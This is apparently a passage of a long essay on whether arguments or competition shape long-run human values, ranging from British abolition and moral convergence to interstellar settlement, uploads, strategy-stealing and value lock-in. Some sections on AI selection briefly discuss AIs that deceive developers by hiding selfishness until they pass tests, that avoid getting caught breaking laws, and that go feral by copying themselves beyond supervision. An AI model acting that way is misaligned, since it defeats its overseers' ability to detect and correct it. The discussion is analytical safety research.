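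But sound arguments need not be what changed their minds. The scores measure what kind of argument people use, and a bad argument about fairness counts as much as a good one. The theory also explains little about ultimate values. As presented in *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war*, it assumes that people are swayed only by arguments they already value. For example, a man may come to support gay marriage because he cares about fairness, without caring about fairness any more or less than before.

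How much people care about fairness, as opposed to loyalty, may depend on something other than argument. *Moral Values and Voting* finds that Americans' values became more communal over roughly a decade, especially in rural areas, whereas a steady shift towards individual rights would have made them less so. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart thought that prosperity makes people care less about security and more about self-expression and individual rights. If he was right, growing wealth could produce much the same pattern as the surveys show, because more people would be open to arguments about harm and fairness, and the positions with the best arguments of that kind would still gain fastest. Morris's energy and Strimling's arguments would then both have caused the same change.

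### Why Britain gave up slavery

Abolition is a better test than most survey questions because a lot of money was at stake. Britain's Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire. The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that economic interests were largely responsible. In his account, the sugar colonies declined after American independence, and British manufacturers came to prefer free trade to protection for colonial sugar.

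Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977) used trade figures to show that the slave colonies were still as important to British trade as ever in the years just before 1807. If Williams was right, their value should have been falling by then. Abolition was also expensive. The government paid slaveholders £20 million in compensation, about 40% of its yearly spending, and Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that Britain's campaign against the slave trade cost it nearly 2% of national income a year for sixty years. A country acting out of economic interest would not have chosen such an expensive policy. A weaker economic explanation is still possible, which is that Britain could act on moral grounds because it was rich enough to bear the expense.

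MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that abolition could easily have failed to happen, and that campaigners made the difference. Many of the first campaigners were Quakers. In 1738 one of them, Benjamin Lay, took a hollow book containing a bladder of red juice to a Quaker meeting and ran a sword through it to show slaveholders what they were doing to their fellow human beings. By 1776 the Quakers of Philadelphia had forbidden their members to own slaves. The movement later gained mass support in Britain, where hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions. The Dutch also had a rich commercial economy, but no popular campaign on that scale, and they kept slavery in Suriname until 1863.

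One comparison between two countries can't prove that campaigners were decisive. But many of the people who signed the petitions had nothing to gain, and quite a few paid more for their sugar as a result. This looks like persuasion, though some of the campaigning, such as putting a sword through a bladder of juice, was spectacle rather than argument.

MacAskill's case is also evidence that chance played a part. If the result depended on a small religious group that happened to have members on both sides of the Atlantic, good arguments were not enough. Others had opposed slavery before without lasting effect. The Chinese emperor Wang Mang, for example, banned the sale of slaves in AD 9 but withdrew the ban within a few years.

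Once Britain had turned against the slave trade, it used treaties, bribes and the Royal Navy as well as persuasion to end the trade elsewhere. In 1850 the navy seized slave ships in Brazilian ports, shortly before Brazil closed its trade. Opposition to slavery spread partly because the country with the strongest navy had come to oppose it. A gene can become common merely because it sits next to a useful one, and something similar may have happened here. Enslaved people, who needed no argument to want freedom, also freed themselves, most successfully in Haiti, where a revolt that began in 1791 ended slavery by force.

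### Does the trend towards liberalism show moral insight?

Abolition is part of a much larger trend. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, the philosopher Michael Huemer describes a worldwide movement towards liberalism, meaning recognising people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity and opposing gratuitous violence and coercion. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. Governments gave up judicial torture and burning at the stake. Slavery, which Aristotle defended, is now illegal in every country.

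Huemer uses this trend to defend moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks. Sceptics say moral beliefs come from emotions, genes and culture, and that we have no reason to expect these to lead us to the truth. Huemer replies that these causes can't explain why so many societies have moved in the same direction on so many issues. He thinks the best explanation is that liberalism is correct and humanity is gradually finding this out. He doesn't claim that most moral beliefs amount to knowledge, and he allows that a society may need centuries to accumulate moral wisdom.

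Cofnas answers that two ordinary causes are enough. The first is self-interest: most people have never liked being bullied, robbed or killed, and they resist when they can. Foragers suppressed would-be tyrants, farming brought tyrants back, and modern people have slowly been removing them again, so Cofnas, like Hanson, sees a partial return to forager values. The second cause is empathy, which grows as life becomes safer, because people who rarely see violence become more sensitive to it. Europeans, for example, went from burning criminals in public to hanging them in private, and in many countries they eventually stopped executing them.

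Cofnas thinks neither the desire for freedom nor empathy tracks moral truth. People want to be free whether or not they have a right to be, and empathy evolved because helping relatives and allies was advantageous. He also doubts that falling violence always reflects a change in values. The US murder rate has dropped by about half since the 1990s, but nobody thinks Americans disapproved of murder less in 1990.

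Self-interest explains a good deal about slavery. American colonists fought for their own freedom and kept their slaves. In 1780 an enslaved woman called Bett heard a public reading of the Massachusetts constitution, which declared all men free and equal, and she sued for her freedom and won. Cofnas asks why, if the colonists had been responding to moral truth all along, they failed to see that she had the same rights. But self-interest can't explain why the court agreed with her, or why British families gave up sugar grown by slaves.

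Cofnas explains the abolition of slavery by appealing to empathy. Abolitionists handed out drawings of captives packed into slave ships, and Harriet Beecher Stowe wrote *Uncle Tom's Cabin* to awaken sympathy. He also notes that white people who lived alongside slaves often formed bonds with them, and that Washington arranged in his will for his slaves to go free after his wife's death. But slaveholders had more contact with slaves than anyone else, and most of them defended slavery to the end. Many of the keenest abolitionists lived in English towns and had never met a slave. Safer lives cannot fully explain abolition either, since Europe's murder rate fell for centuries while its slave trade grew.

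Huemer's explanation also has trouble with the timing. If careful thinkers can see that slavery is wrong, it is odd that Aristotle missed it and that a lasting movement against slavery took another two thousand years to appear. Huemer can reply that moral knowledge is difficult, but then his theory would fit almost any date. MacAskill's view that abolition nearly didn't happen makes this problem worse, because a discovery that people nearly missed is weak evidence that they can reliably make such discoveries.

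The limits of the trend also support Cofnas's view somewhat. He points out that liberal principles apply mostly to fellow citizens. The US government spends less than 1% of its budget on foreign aid, and in a 2017 poll 57% of likely voters thought even this was too much. Foreigners can't vote in American elections or organise strikes there, so if self-interest drives the trend, they should get less. The falling support for immigrants' rights in Strimling's data fits this pattern. However, concern for animals has grown even though they have no political power. Empathy can explain this, and so can the argument that suffering matters whoever feels it.

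Cofnas concedes that convergence by itself supports neither side, and that people's verdicts will depend partly on what they already thought about moral truth. But people can change their values by reflection even if there are no moral truths. Someone might see a drawing of a slave ship, imagine lying in the hold, and decide that she can't consistently condemn kidnapping in Bristol and allow it in Africa. She would have changed her view by reflection, even if Cofnas is right about where her sympathy came from. His explanation therefore removes Huemer's evidence for moral realism, but it doesn't show that reasoning played little part in changing values.

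### Arguments as part of cultural evolution

Strimling and colleagues call the process they study cultural evolution, and a sound argument against slavery that spreads because it convinces people is a case of both reflection and selection. The two are rival explanations only when they favor different outcomes. Foragers lost their land to farmers despite being healthier, which is evidence for selection. Britain paid to give up a profitable slave trade, which is evidence for persuasion, though that episode lasted decades and the spread of farming lasted millennia.

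Persuasion will show up in surveys before slow selection does. The value that took 466 years to spread from 1% of people to half would have reached only 1.5% after the first forty, a change too small for pollsters to report. Assadi adds that technology has recently changed too fast for selection to finish at any one stage. He accepts that choice and imitation play a larger part in the modern world than selection does, but thinks this might reverse if technology stops changing. If Hanson is right that selection on shared norms has weakened, it has been unusually easy for arguments to influence values in the past few centuries.

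They may also be a period when arguments had only just begun to matter. For most of history few people could read, and rulers could kill anyone who disagreed with them. Strimling told Nautilus that opinion moves only if people have effective arguments and the questions are under discussion. The future influence of reasoning might range from almost none, if there is no free debate, to more than it has ever had, if debate is free everywhere.

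To offset differences in population growth, arguments would have to keep persuading people. Suppose arguments make the odds that a person holds some view rise 1.9-fold per decade for forty years, the rate the surveys recorded for homosexuality, and then stop working. If the people who reject the view grow in number one percentage point a year faster than everyone else, and their children all reject it too, they will undo the change in about 260 years. But if arguments keep converting about 1% of them each year, they will lose that advantage, as the fast-growing sect did.

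## Which values would survive long competition

If competition outweighs argument in the long run, a lot depends on which values it favours. Hanson expects descendants who value having descendants, but they might or might not also love music and keep their promises. Some writers fear that competition would remove almost everything people now care about, possibly including consciousness. Others think a kind and happy civilisation could keep up with a ruthless one while giving up almost nothing.

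### Settlers who never stop

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modeled how competition might affect settlers spreading between the stars. In the model, a probe lands at a star, builds a colony and launches more probes, many of which break down or hit dust on the way. Whoever lands first keeps the star, because a claim to a star that nobody has reached seems hard to enforce.

Suppose a new colony can launch one probe immediately, and that the number doubles for every ten years it waits. Each flight covers ten light-years in twenty years, and one probe in fifty survives. A colony that waits a century can launch 1,024 probes and expect about twenty daughter colonies. A colony that launches after 56 years has about 50 probes and expects one daughter, but its lineage advances ten light-years every 76 years, while the patient lineage takes 120. After 12,000 years the patient lineage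 has far more colonies, but they extend only 1,000 light-years from home, while the hasty lineage holds the frontier at about 1,570.

Hanson's general argument has the same form. If settlers at the frontier could regularly leave more than one surviving daughter colony each, some could sacrifice a few daughters to launch earlier or fly further, and they would overtake the rest. This can continue until they have no daughters to spare, so at a stable frontier all the probes from one star produce, on average, a single new colony. Sturdier probes also become so valuable that, if the death rate in flight is constant, settlers would swap a trillion ordinary probes for a million that are twice as good at surviving the trip.

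In this example, a colony that spends a tenth of its output on concert halls has to wait about a year and a half longer before it can expect one surviving daughter colony. Its lineage spreads only 2% more slowly, but the delay recurs at every star, so it falls further behind. This happens without anyone planning it if settlers' values vary or can change, colonies are free to act on them, and the competition lasts long enough.

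The model's predictions are less bleak for the regions behind the frontier. Settlers there are under less pressure to hurry, and Hanson predicts large quiet areas with vast unused resources. (He was partly trying to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens.) But he also expects few settlers to stay in those areas and most stragglers to be rushing to catch up, so there might be hardly anyone to enjoy those resources.

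Selection of this kind needs many generations. *Space races* notes that Hanson's settlers make short hops, whereas probes that could travel very long distances would settle the same space in a few generations, giving selection much less opportunity to act. Hanson (2008) wrote that the mix of "personalities" among future settlers also depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

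### A rich world with nobody in it

The settlers in Hanson's model might at least be conscious, but in *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) described how competition could eliminate even consciousness. He imagined "uploads", software copies of human minds, that can buy mental skills from one another. An upload might stop doing its own arithmetic because a specialist does it better, then hire a language module to put its thoughts into words, and finally pay an executive module to make its decisions. Some uploads might enjoy using their own abilities, as some people enjoy knitting their own cardigans, but they would be outcompeted by uploads that outsource them.

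Bostrom worries that the most efficient arrangement of modules might not be conscious, though he has no objection to minds made of silicon. The result could be a society far richer and cleverer than ours that contains nobody whose welfare matters. He allows that the most efficient arrangement might instead be close to a human mind, if each module has to fit the others closely, but he sees no strong reason to expect this.

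In his second scenario, the workers stay conscious but have no fun. People now enjoy jokes, sport, friendship and philosophy because the dispositions behind these pleasures helped their ancestors. If future success depends on constant drudgery to improve the eighth decimal place of some economic measure, selection will favour workers who do nothing else.

Bostrom considered the hope that art and play might survive as ways of showing off. Animals and people prove their strength, wealth or talent with displays that take a lot of effort or resources, and art and play could serve the same purpose. He doubted this would save them, for three reasons. Many displays serve to attract mates, and uploads can copy themselves instead. Reliable inspection might also replace display, much as a bank looks at a customer's statements instead of their Rolex. And many displays are worthless in themselves, such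 as the ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs destroyed huge amounts of their own property.

The point about inspection also weakens Hanson's suggestion that future agents would keep a variety of values for show, to attract allies. If allies could read an agent's mind, they would see whether it really loved the harvest festival, and it would gain nothing by pretending.

A group can lose a competition without dying out. Suppose a billion people who live for friendship and art never change in number, while a billion others grow by 1% a year. After a thousand years, the art lovers are about 0.005% of the population. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because the others would have used up resources that could have supported many more good lives. Someone who cares mainly about whether good lives continue at all might be fairly content with it, provided that the art lovers could defend what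 they own, which Bostrom doubts they could do forever.

He also doesn't think people could protect such lives just by paying for them. Some of their descendants may stop caring about friendship and art, and those who still care may each leave the expense to others. He isn't predicting either scenario, and says there is no strong reason to think evolution leads there by default or to think it doesn't.

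### Racing first and enjoying it later

The purple-loving sect shrank because its members bought paint with resources that their neighbours used to raise children. They could have raised children for a thousand years before buying any paint, and selection would not have acted against their love of purple during that time.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave this idea its usual name in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that whatever an AI with bad goals could do to influence the distant future, a group of humans with similar resources could do something analogous and gain about as much "flexible influence", meaning power they can use for any purpose later. The name comes from a proof in game theory in which one player borrows the other's winning strategy. Christiano proposed it as a working assumption for other arguments and listed ways it could fail.

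Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term future, had made a similar case about space in 2012. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations, the Eudaimonians, who want to fill the universe with happy lives, and the Locusts, who only want to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians should expand just as fast and make happy lives once there was nowhere left to reach. The only difference is that their probes would have to carry instructions for making those lives, which might add one part in a billion to each probe's data. Since most of a probe isn't data, this might slow it by one part in a trillion. After ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, or about four days late.

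We can check how much precision this argument needs. Suppose the two civilisations start ten light-years apart at the same moment and spread in all directions. Whichever arrives first at a place keeps it, and they can reach everything within ten billion light-years. If we ignore the expansion of space, we can work out the slower side's share from geometry.

| How much slower | Share of the reachable universe |
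|---|---|
| 1 part in a trillion | 49.96% |
| 1 part in 10 billion | 46% |
| 1 part in a billion | 12.5% |
| 1 part in 100 million | About 0.01% |
| 1 part in 50 | A ball about 500 light-years across |

Shulman's estimate could be a hundred times too low without changing the result much, but if it were ten thousand times too low, the Eudaimonians would lose nearly everything. Starting farther apart helps them. If the two sides started a million light-years apart, the Eudaimonians could be slower by one part in 10,000 and still get an eighth. The bottom row shows the result for settlers who built concert halls along the way.

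The universe also has to be finite for practical purposes, because with endless stars in every direction, even a tiny disadvantage would eventually decide the competition. The competition does have an end, since space is expanding and carries distant galaxies out of reach.

Hanson replied to Shulman that the plan could work if the patient side held a large part of the early frontier, but that it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. Another reader worried that a probe that runs out of energy might experience something like starvation.

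The plan also requires that an aim survive billions of years in which nobody acts on it. Bostrom and Shulman both point out that digital copies can be checked against each other, so random copying errors need not be a problem. Bostrom is less confident about minds that learn, grow and combine with other minds, because it may be impossible to foresee what they will want.

Christiano himself raised a more immediate difficulty, which is that someone who cares less about the distant future than a rival does will set aside less for it. Suppose that humans and AIs each start with half of all resources, but humans save only 60% of theirs for the long term while the AIs save everything. Humans then hold 37.5% of the resources saved for the long term. Christiano called this a one-time loss that doesn't affect the rest of the argument. Wei Dai, commenting on his post, replied that even a one-time loss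 could waste much of the universe's potential value, and that people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano shared part of this worry, since people might hand their resources to a badly designed AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

### Where copying fails

In a 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, Joe Carlsmith separated several problems that people often treat as one. He thinks human workers will eventually lose to machines at almost every job, but this does not determine what happens to human values. Parents who want to keep their children safe don't need to be good at fighting if they can hire a security guard. Highly competitive AIs might serve human values in the same way. People would first have to learn how to give AIs the right goals, which is hard and might put careful developers at a disadvantage. Carlsmith was mainly concerned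 with what could still go wrong if people succeeded.

Competition could become a race that everyone would rather avoid. Suppose that settlers have to burn each galaxy to reach the next, ten million light-years away, and that the race ends ten billion light-years from home. Only the outermost shell survives, about 0.3% of the total. A civilisation that wants happy lives and one that wants paperclips would both do far better by agreeing to slow down and split the universe. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such bargains, because nobody wants the waste.

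Locusts, as he uses the word, value growth and consumption for their own sake, so a deal to burn less would give them less of what they want. If burning a galaxy makes the next trip slightly faster, the Eudaimonians can copy the Locusts only by destroying galaxies they hoped to use. Shulman's answer still helps somewhat, since the Eudaimonians could burn early galaxies and save the last ones, but they might end up with only half of a very small total.

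Carlsmith listed other cases where good agents can't or won't copy the winning strategy. They may refuse to lie or steal. The most effective methods may involve suffering or tyranny, which would be bad in themselves however well the winners behaved later. Good agents may have to protect fragile humans, while their rivals have no one to protect. They may devote a lot of resources to keeping their values from changing, which a rival who doesn't care what its successors want can use elsewhere. Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion than others. Agents who never stop to ask whether they are making a mistake may also move faster.

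These are only possibilities, and Carlsmith admitted that he chose the rival to suit the problem. It would be very surprising if no imaginable set of values had any advantage over ours. Which rivals will actually appear is a more practical question, but there is hardly any evidence about it. He also pointed out that competitors don't form a single ranking, because the winner depends on the environment. For example, a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

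Which values survive depends heavily on how easily settlers could defend a star they already held. One person who responded to the talk put the probability that defenders would have the advantage at about 80%, since attackers have to send everything across enormous distances. On that view, ignoring the Locusts would reduce the future's expected value by only about 20%. But this is a guess, because no one has fought a war between stars or done the engineering for one.

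Carlsmith also doubts that a Locust world would have to be as empty as Bostrom feared. Locusts would need to build spaceships and solve new problems, and perhaps any mind that can do this and can model itself is conscious. Their world might be as varied as an ecosystem. He finds it harder to believe that love or concern for the weak would survive, and he thinks unlimited competition could plausibly be so bad that the best futures would need to limit it.

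### Did competition make people kind?

In a December 2025 keynote, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that human evolution counts against the pessimistic view that competition destroys everything of value. Millions of years of harsh competition produced humans, who value friendship, love and fairness.

Millidge thinks competition produced many human values because they help people cooperate. A group that works together can beat individuals who fight each other, but only if its members stop cheats from taking advantage. Affection keeps partners together, and anger deters cheating. Envy is useful too, because cooperation tends to break down when one member becomes far stronger than the rest. Curiosity and play help animals learn. Abstract ideals such as justice and duty came later, as societies put rules of cooperation into words and taught them to children.

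He also doubts that competition makes everything the same. Plankton compete fiercely for light and nutrients in a fairly uniform ocean, yet no single species has taken over. When one type becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, and each new species creates openings for more. The result is a stable mixture of the kind Hofbauer and Sigmund describe. This variety is some comfort to people who fear a universe of identical machines, but plankton don't lead rich lives, and variety wouldn't make a world of unconscious software any better.

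Millidge is least optimistic about slack, meaning freedom from competitive pressure. He says creatures drift without pressure, and since most directions lead away from whatever worked, they tend to become less fit, and strange in ways that nobody values. Hanson makes a similar complaint about modern norms. But Millidge's argument leaves out reflection. Britain could afford to give up the slave trade partly because it was rich, and the people who petitioned against it were not drifting at random. Slack can let people act on an argument that costs them money, even though it can also let a bad custom survive.

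Several people who responded to the talk thought Millidge had confused valuing friendship with finding it useful. Someone who helps a neighbour only because it is useful will stop when it no longer is. Evolution gave humans an attachment to friends that can outlast its usefulness. A clever AI might see that cooperation is useful without acquiring that attachment. One of these critics concluded that no natural force, including competition and slack, reliably produces goodness. Millidge mostly agreed, claiming only that competition can produce goodness and did so in humans.

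Another commenter asked what humans had done to other animals. Cooperation among people of roughly equal strength did not benefit chickens. This fits Millidge's account, in which cooperative values need agents of similar power who remember each other's behaviour and gain from trade. He also thinks these values work as rules of thumb for creatures that can't calculate the best moment to betray someone. Advanced AIs might not meet several of these conditions. One might be far stronger than the rest, and others might merge instead of forming friendships, or have enough computing power to calculate in advance when to betray each other.

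Bostrom warned in a 2004 paper about using human history as evidence here. Even if life died out early on 99.9% of planets, anyone able to look back would be on a planet where it survived. Similarly, creatures shaped by competition will probably approve of whatever values it gave them. Human history shows that competition can produce kindness, but it can't show how often this will happen, because it is a single case judged by the people it produced.

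### Breeding machines

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection would favour selfish AIs. AI systems differ from one another, developers copy features of the successful ones, and some systems spread more than others, so the basic conditions for selection are in place. Competing companies and armies will adopt whatever works best. Hendrycks compared an AI told never to break the law with one told not to get caught. The second has more options, so it will sometimes do better and never has to do worse. AIs could also go through a huge number of generations in one human lifetime, so selection would be much faster than it is in animals.

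In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that dog breeding meets the same conditions, yet it has made many dogs gentle. Like breeders, AI developers have reasons to reject any system that deceives them or tries to gain power. Whether selection makes AI selfish therefore depends on who does the selecting and what traits they select for.

Boudry and Friederich think domesticated AIs could still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army might select AIs for how well they kill. They also agree with Hendrycks that AIs that "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing time and money, could be a grave danger.

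A breeder can also be fooled, since an AI that understood the test might hide its selfishness until it had passed. Boudry and Friederich object that the AI would already have to be selfish to do this, so the deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is a fair reply to an argument about natural selection, but it is less reassuring about AI, because the first selfish system could arise through an accident of training. Their comparison also works best when breeders can reject candidates without losing much. A dog breeder loses little by rejecting a fierce puppy, but a company that rejects a profitable system may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. Hendrycks's argument is therefore strongest when competition also selects among developers.

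AI could also change values without being selfish. In a 2025 paper on how humanity might gradually lose influence, Jan Kulveit and co-authors argued that culture has served people reasonably well partly because it depended on them to spread. A custom that ruined everyone who followed it would eventually run out of followers. If AIs come to write much of what people read and pass ideas to one another, an idea could spread widely regardless of its effect on the humans who held it. This might happen even if every AI did what its user asked. A hundred million lonely people might each ask for a companion that always agrees, without any of them wanting a society in which people no longer learn to get along with each other.

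## Whether competition could be stopped, and what a long reflection would require

People could avoid such futures if they could stop competition, or at least decide where to allow it. Assadi describes what that would take. He calls a future evolutionary if competition pushes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen, as happened when farming spread. Such a future might still turn out well. His definition excludes competition set up for a purpose, such as an election, and compromises that delight nobody but the leading powers would have accepted in advance.

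He sees three ways to escape this competition. A world government could ban practices that give their users an advantage but lead to outcomes people don't want. Without a world government, separate powers could agree on the same bans and enforce them. Even without such an agreement, defence might be so much easier than attack that communities could ignore their rivals. On the island, a council could limit the size of saver families, or the savers could promise to limit it themselves. Failing both, the spenders could build a wall, which would let them keep their fields and feasts even as they became a minority.

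### A lower bound

Assadi multiplies the chances that each of these conditions is missing, which gives a minimum for the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

He gives no numbers. If we make up probabilities for illustration, we might get 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.21. Someone who held those probabilities should give an evolutionary future at least a 21% chance, or about 19% if they also think there is a 10% chance that extinction or an AI takeover comes first.

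The later numbers apply only if the earlier conditions have failed. A world that couldn't unite may also be bad at treaties, and if that raises the middle number to 0.9, the minimum becomes 27%. To get the minimum below 1%, a person has to be about 79% confident of escape at every step, or nearly certain of escape at one step.

The calculation also assumes that competition decides the outcome whenever all three conditions are absent. That is probably true over a million years, but less clearly true over a few hundred. Assadi mentions that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions seem to hold back their economies. These countries have kept the restrictions even though no world government protects them from their competitors. Competition might also lead somewhere people would have chosen, much as Millidge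 thinks it once led to kindness. If there is a one in four chance of escaping in ways like these, the 21% falls to about 16%.

But the true probability could also be much higher than the minimum, because each condition makes escape possible but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose half of all possible world governments would fail to control competition. With the numbers above, that adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the total rises from 21% to 46%.

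### Why a world government might not be enough

A world government, as Assadi uses the term, has a monopoly on the legitimate use of force everywhere that people live, including in space. It could ban advantageous practices, but it might not want to, or might not know which ones to ban, since that requires knowing where today's decisions will lead. If it does act, its subjects will compete for its favour, and Hanson expects selection to continue through that competition. The government may also fall, and even if it lasted a million years before breaking up into rival states, it would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time that Earth can support life.

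History gives mixed evidence about whether such a government will ever exist. Bands of foragers gave way to cities, then to empires, and then to a world economy with one or a few superpowers, so the next step might be a single state. But no state has ever ruled the world, and today's global bodies mostly lack force. The International Atomic Energy Agency can refuse to help a country with nuclear power if it seems to be building a bomb, but it can't send in troops. A new ideology might succeed where these bodies haven't. In AD 600, anyone wondering whether one state would rule the Middle East and North Africa would have considered Persia and Byzantium and failed to foresee the rise of Islam.

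The other way to stop competition is conquest. Britain went from about 1% of the world economy to about 15% after it industrialised, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. That figure is a little high, because Britain's output grew about seventeenfold relative to everyone else's combined, and the same relative gain would take a country from 15% to about 76%. Even a huge economic lead might not be enough, because a poorer country can use weapons to deter an attack. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but it has nuclear weapons and enough artillery to devastate Seoul.

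Assadi advises people who fear competition to be cautious about working for a world government, and cites the economist Bryan Caplan's worry about a totalitarian one. Its subjects would have no outside world to compare it with, and it could stagnate without falling behind any rival. Caplan adds that stagnation might even make such a government more secure, since rulers can apply the rule "avoid all change" more easily than they can guess which changes are dangerous.

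### Agreements without a ruler

In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey had to stop one another from taking too many fish. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, and drew lots for them. Each day everybody moved along by one spot, so over the year they all had a turn at the best places. They enforced the rules themselves, which was fairly easy because anyone who went to a good spot on the wrong day would meet the fisher assigned to it. On a larger scale, governments cooperated to limit the use of CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

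Agreements about more important things are harder. Assadi draws on the political scientist James Fearon, who explained how rational countries can fight wars that leave both worse off. Each side may have secrets about its own strength that it can't safely reveal. It may also be unable to commit itself to keeping an agreement. Suppose two countries agree that the stronger would win a war with 60% probability, so they give it 60% of some disputed land. The extra land makes it stronger. If its chance of winning rises to 75%, it can ask for more the next year. Expecting this, the weaker country may prefer to fight at once.

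Technology might help with both problems. Cryptography could let a country prove a fact about its forces without revealing anything else. Countries could put large sums in escrow and forfeit them if they cheat. Bostrom and Shulman have suggested "treaty bots", robots that two rivals build together to enforce their agreement. But each side must trust the joint machine. Entrants to a 2015 programming competition had to write code that would appear to verify nuclear disarmament honestly while letting one side cheat. The winning program looked harmless, but it could change how much data it analysed so that an object with very little fissile material would pass as a real warhead. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling fakes.

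Assadi isn't convinced by writers who expect advanced AIs to avoid these problems by showing each other their code. If such AIs resemble today's neural networks, they may understand their own workings about as poorly as people understand their own brains.

Agreement would be much easier if everybody wanted the same things. People might come to share more values as they learn more facts, discover moral truths, or reach similar conclusions through careful thought. But anyone who proposes a long reflection can't rely on this, because the reflection is supposed to produce the shared values and has to hold competition back before they exist.

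A community can defend its values without any agreement with its competitors. Foragers in the Andaman Islands kept their way of life for thousands of years partly because farmers on the mainland couldn't reach them. Better ships ended that protection, though a few islanders still live by foraging. Distance may give longer-lasting protection in tens of billions of years, when the expansion of space will have carried groups of galaxies out of one another's reach. To last until then, a community whose values put it at a competitive disadvantage would have to compete as hard as everyone else.

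Stars might become easy to defend much sooner. That would stop conquest, but whoever was strongest when settlement began could claim and keep most of them. Competition would end, and nearly everything would belong to those whose values it had favoured until then.

### Values that can be copied exactly

Values change even in societies without dangerous neighbours, because people die and their children disagree with them. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any work a human can, might end this. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill published by Forethought, describes how it might work. A dominant power writes a constitution, trains an AI to understand and enforce it, stores copies of that AI in several places, and puts the AI in charge of robot police and soldiers.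 The enforcing AIs will learn and change as they work, so somebody occasionally loads the original to check that their goals are still the same. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever Americans disagree about their constitution.

Keeping several copies makes random damage almost irrelevant. Suppose eleven sites each hold a copy, each copy has a 1% chance of being corrupted each year, and the sites compare copies every New Year and repair any that differ from the majority. They would lose the original only if six or more copies were corrupted in the same year. If the failures are independent, this happens about once in two billion years.

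A bigger danger is a failure that affects every copy at once, such as a mistake in the original or a hacker who can break into all eleven sites. There may also be no separate file of values to protect, because a neural network's values may be mixed up with its knowledge, and it has to keep learning to be useful. The stored original doesn't learn, but after a thousand years it might not understand the disputes it has to judge.

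Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in as a large drop in uncertainty about how something will turn out in the long run. A locked-in society can therefore still change. It might go through booms and busts forever, or keep a rule for revising its own values. A constitution that guaranteed free debate and fair elections would also be locked in if nobody could ever overturn it.

MacAskill thinks other technologies could have similar effects. A dictator might stop ageing, or fill every government post with digital copies of himself. Rulers might design citizens who sincerely approve of them, and would then not need secret police. People might also alter their own minds, as a religious zealot might do so that no evidence could shake his faith. Some of these changes would be dangerous even without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck thought that new scientific ideas win mainly because their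 opponents die. If moral ideas spread in the same way, parents who could choose their children's values might end moral progress, even if they meant well.

A regime wouldn't need all these tools at the start. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which leaders who are secure for ten years use that time to become secure for the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. Suppose a regime has a 5% chance of falling in each of these periods. It would have about a 42% chance of surviving the 17 periods needed to last a million years, but it would certainly fall eventually. If the risk also halved each period, starting from 5%, the regime would have about a 90% chance of lasting forever. Permanent control therefore requires the risk per period to shrink fast enough, as well as longer periods in power.

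For values to stop changing in this way, developers must be able to give an AI the goals they intend and check that they have succeeded. Those who control the AI must also want to hold on to power, and must be safe from rivals. MacAskill thinks the desire for power is the condition most easily met, since rulers have so often tried to destroy competing beliefs. The crusade that Pope Innocent III launched against the Cathars in 1209, for example, killed about 200,000 people. MacAskill also expects AI to give one country or alliance a decisive lead. Even so, he estimates that this century will remove only about a third of the variance in how good the future could be. *Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) argues that people can therefore affect the distant future by influencing what becomes locked in, as well as by preventing extinction.

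### When stable values have a price

Safety from rivals is the hardest of these requirements, because protecting values may be a competitive disadvantage. An AI that cares what its successors want has to check each of them before handing over power, while a rival that would accept any powerful successor does not.

Suppose two civilisations start out equal. The careful one checks its successors so thoroughly that its values never change, but the checking slows its growth from 10% a year to 9%. The reckless one grows at 10%, but each year 0.5% of those who hold its original values drift to new ones and never come back. After 500 years, the careful civilisation makes up about 1% of the combined population. In the reckless one, only about 8% still hold the founders' values. About nine-tenths of the combined population therefore have values that neither civilisation started with.

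Now suppose the careful civilisation gives up a single year's growth to solve the problem once, and can then copy its values without losing any more. It keeps about 48% of the total forever, so its long-run share depends heavily on whether the loss of growth recurs.

A mature civilisation that can take stars apart could check a new mind a thousand times using a tiny fraction of its resources. It would have a strong reason to do so, because a successor with the wrong goals might attack it. But the minds being checked will become more powerful along with those checking them, and if each new design works differently from the last, what engineers learnt about earlier designs may not carry over. Haste also brings the largest gains where resources are unclaimed, so values might change most at the frontier and stay more stable behind it.

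History provides a little evidence that controlling what people think puts a society at a continuing disadvantage, since the societies that have tried hardest to do it are not the most powerful ones today. But those societies relied on censors and informers, who are expensive and make enemies, whereas copying a file is cheap.

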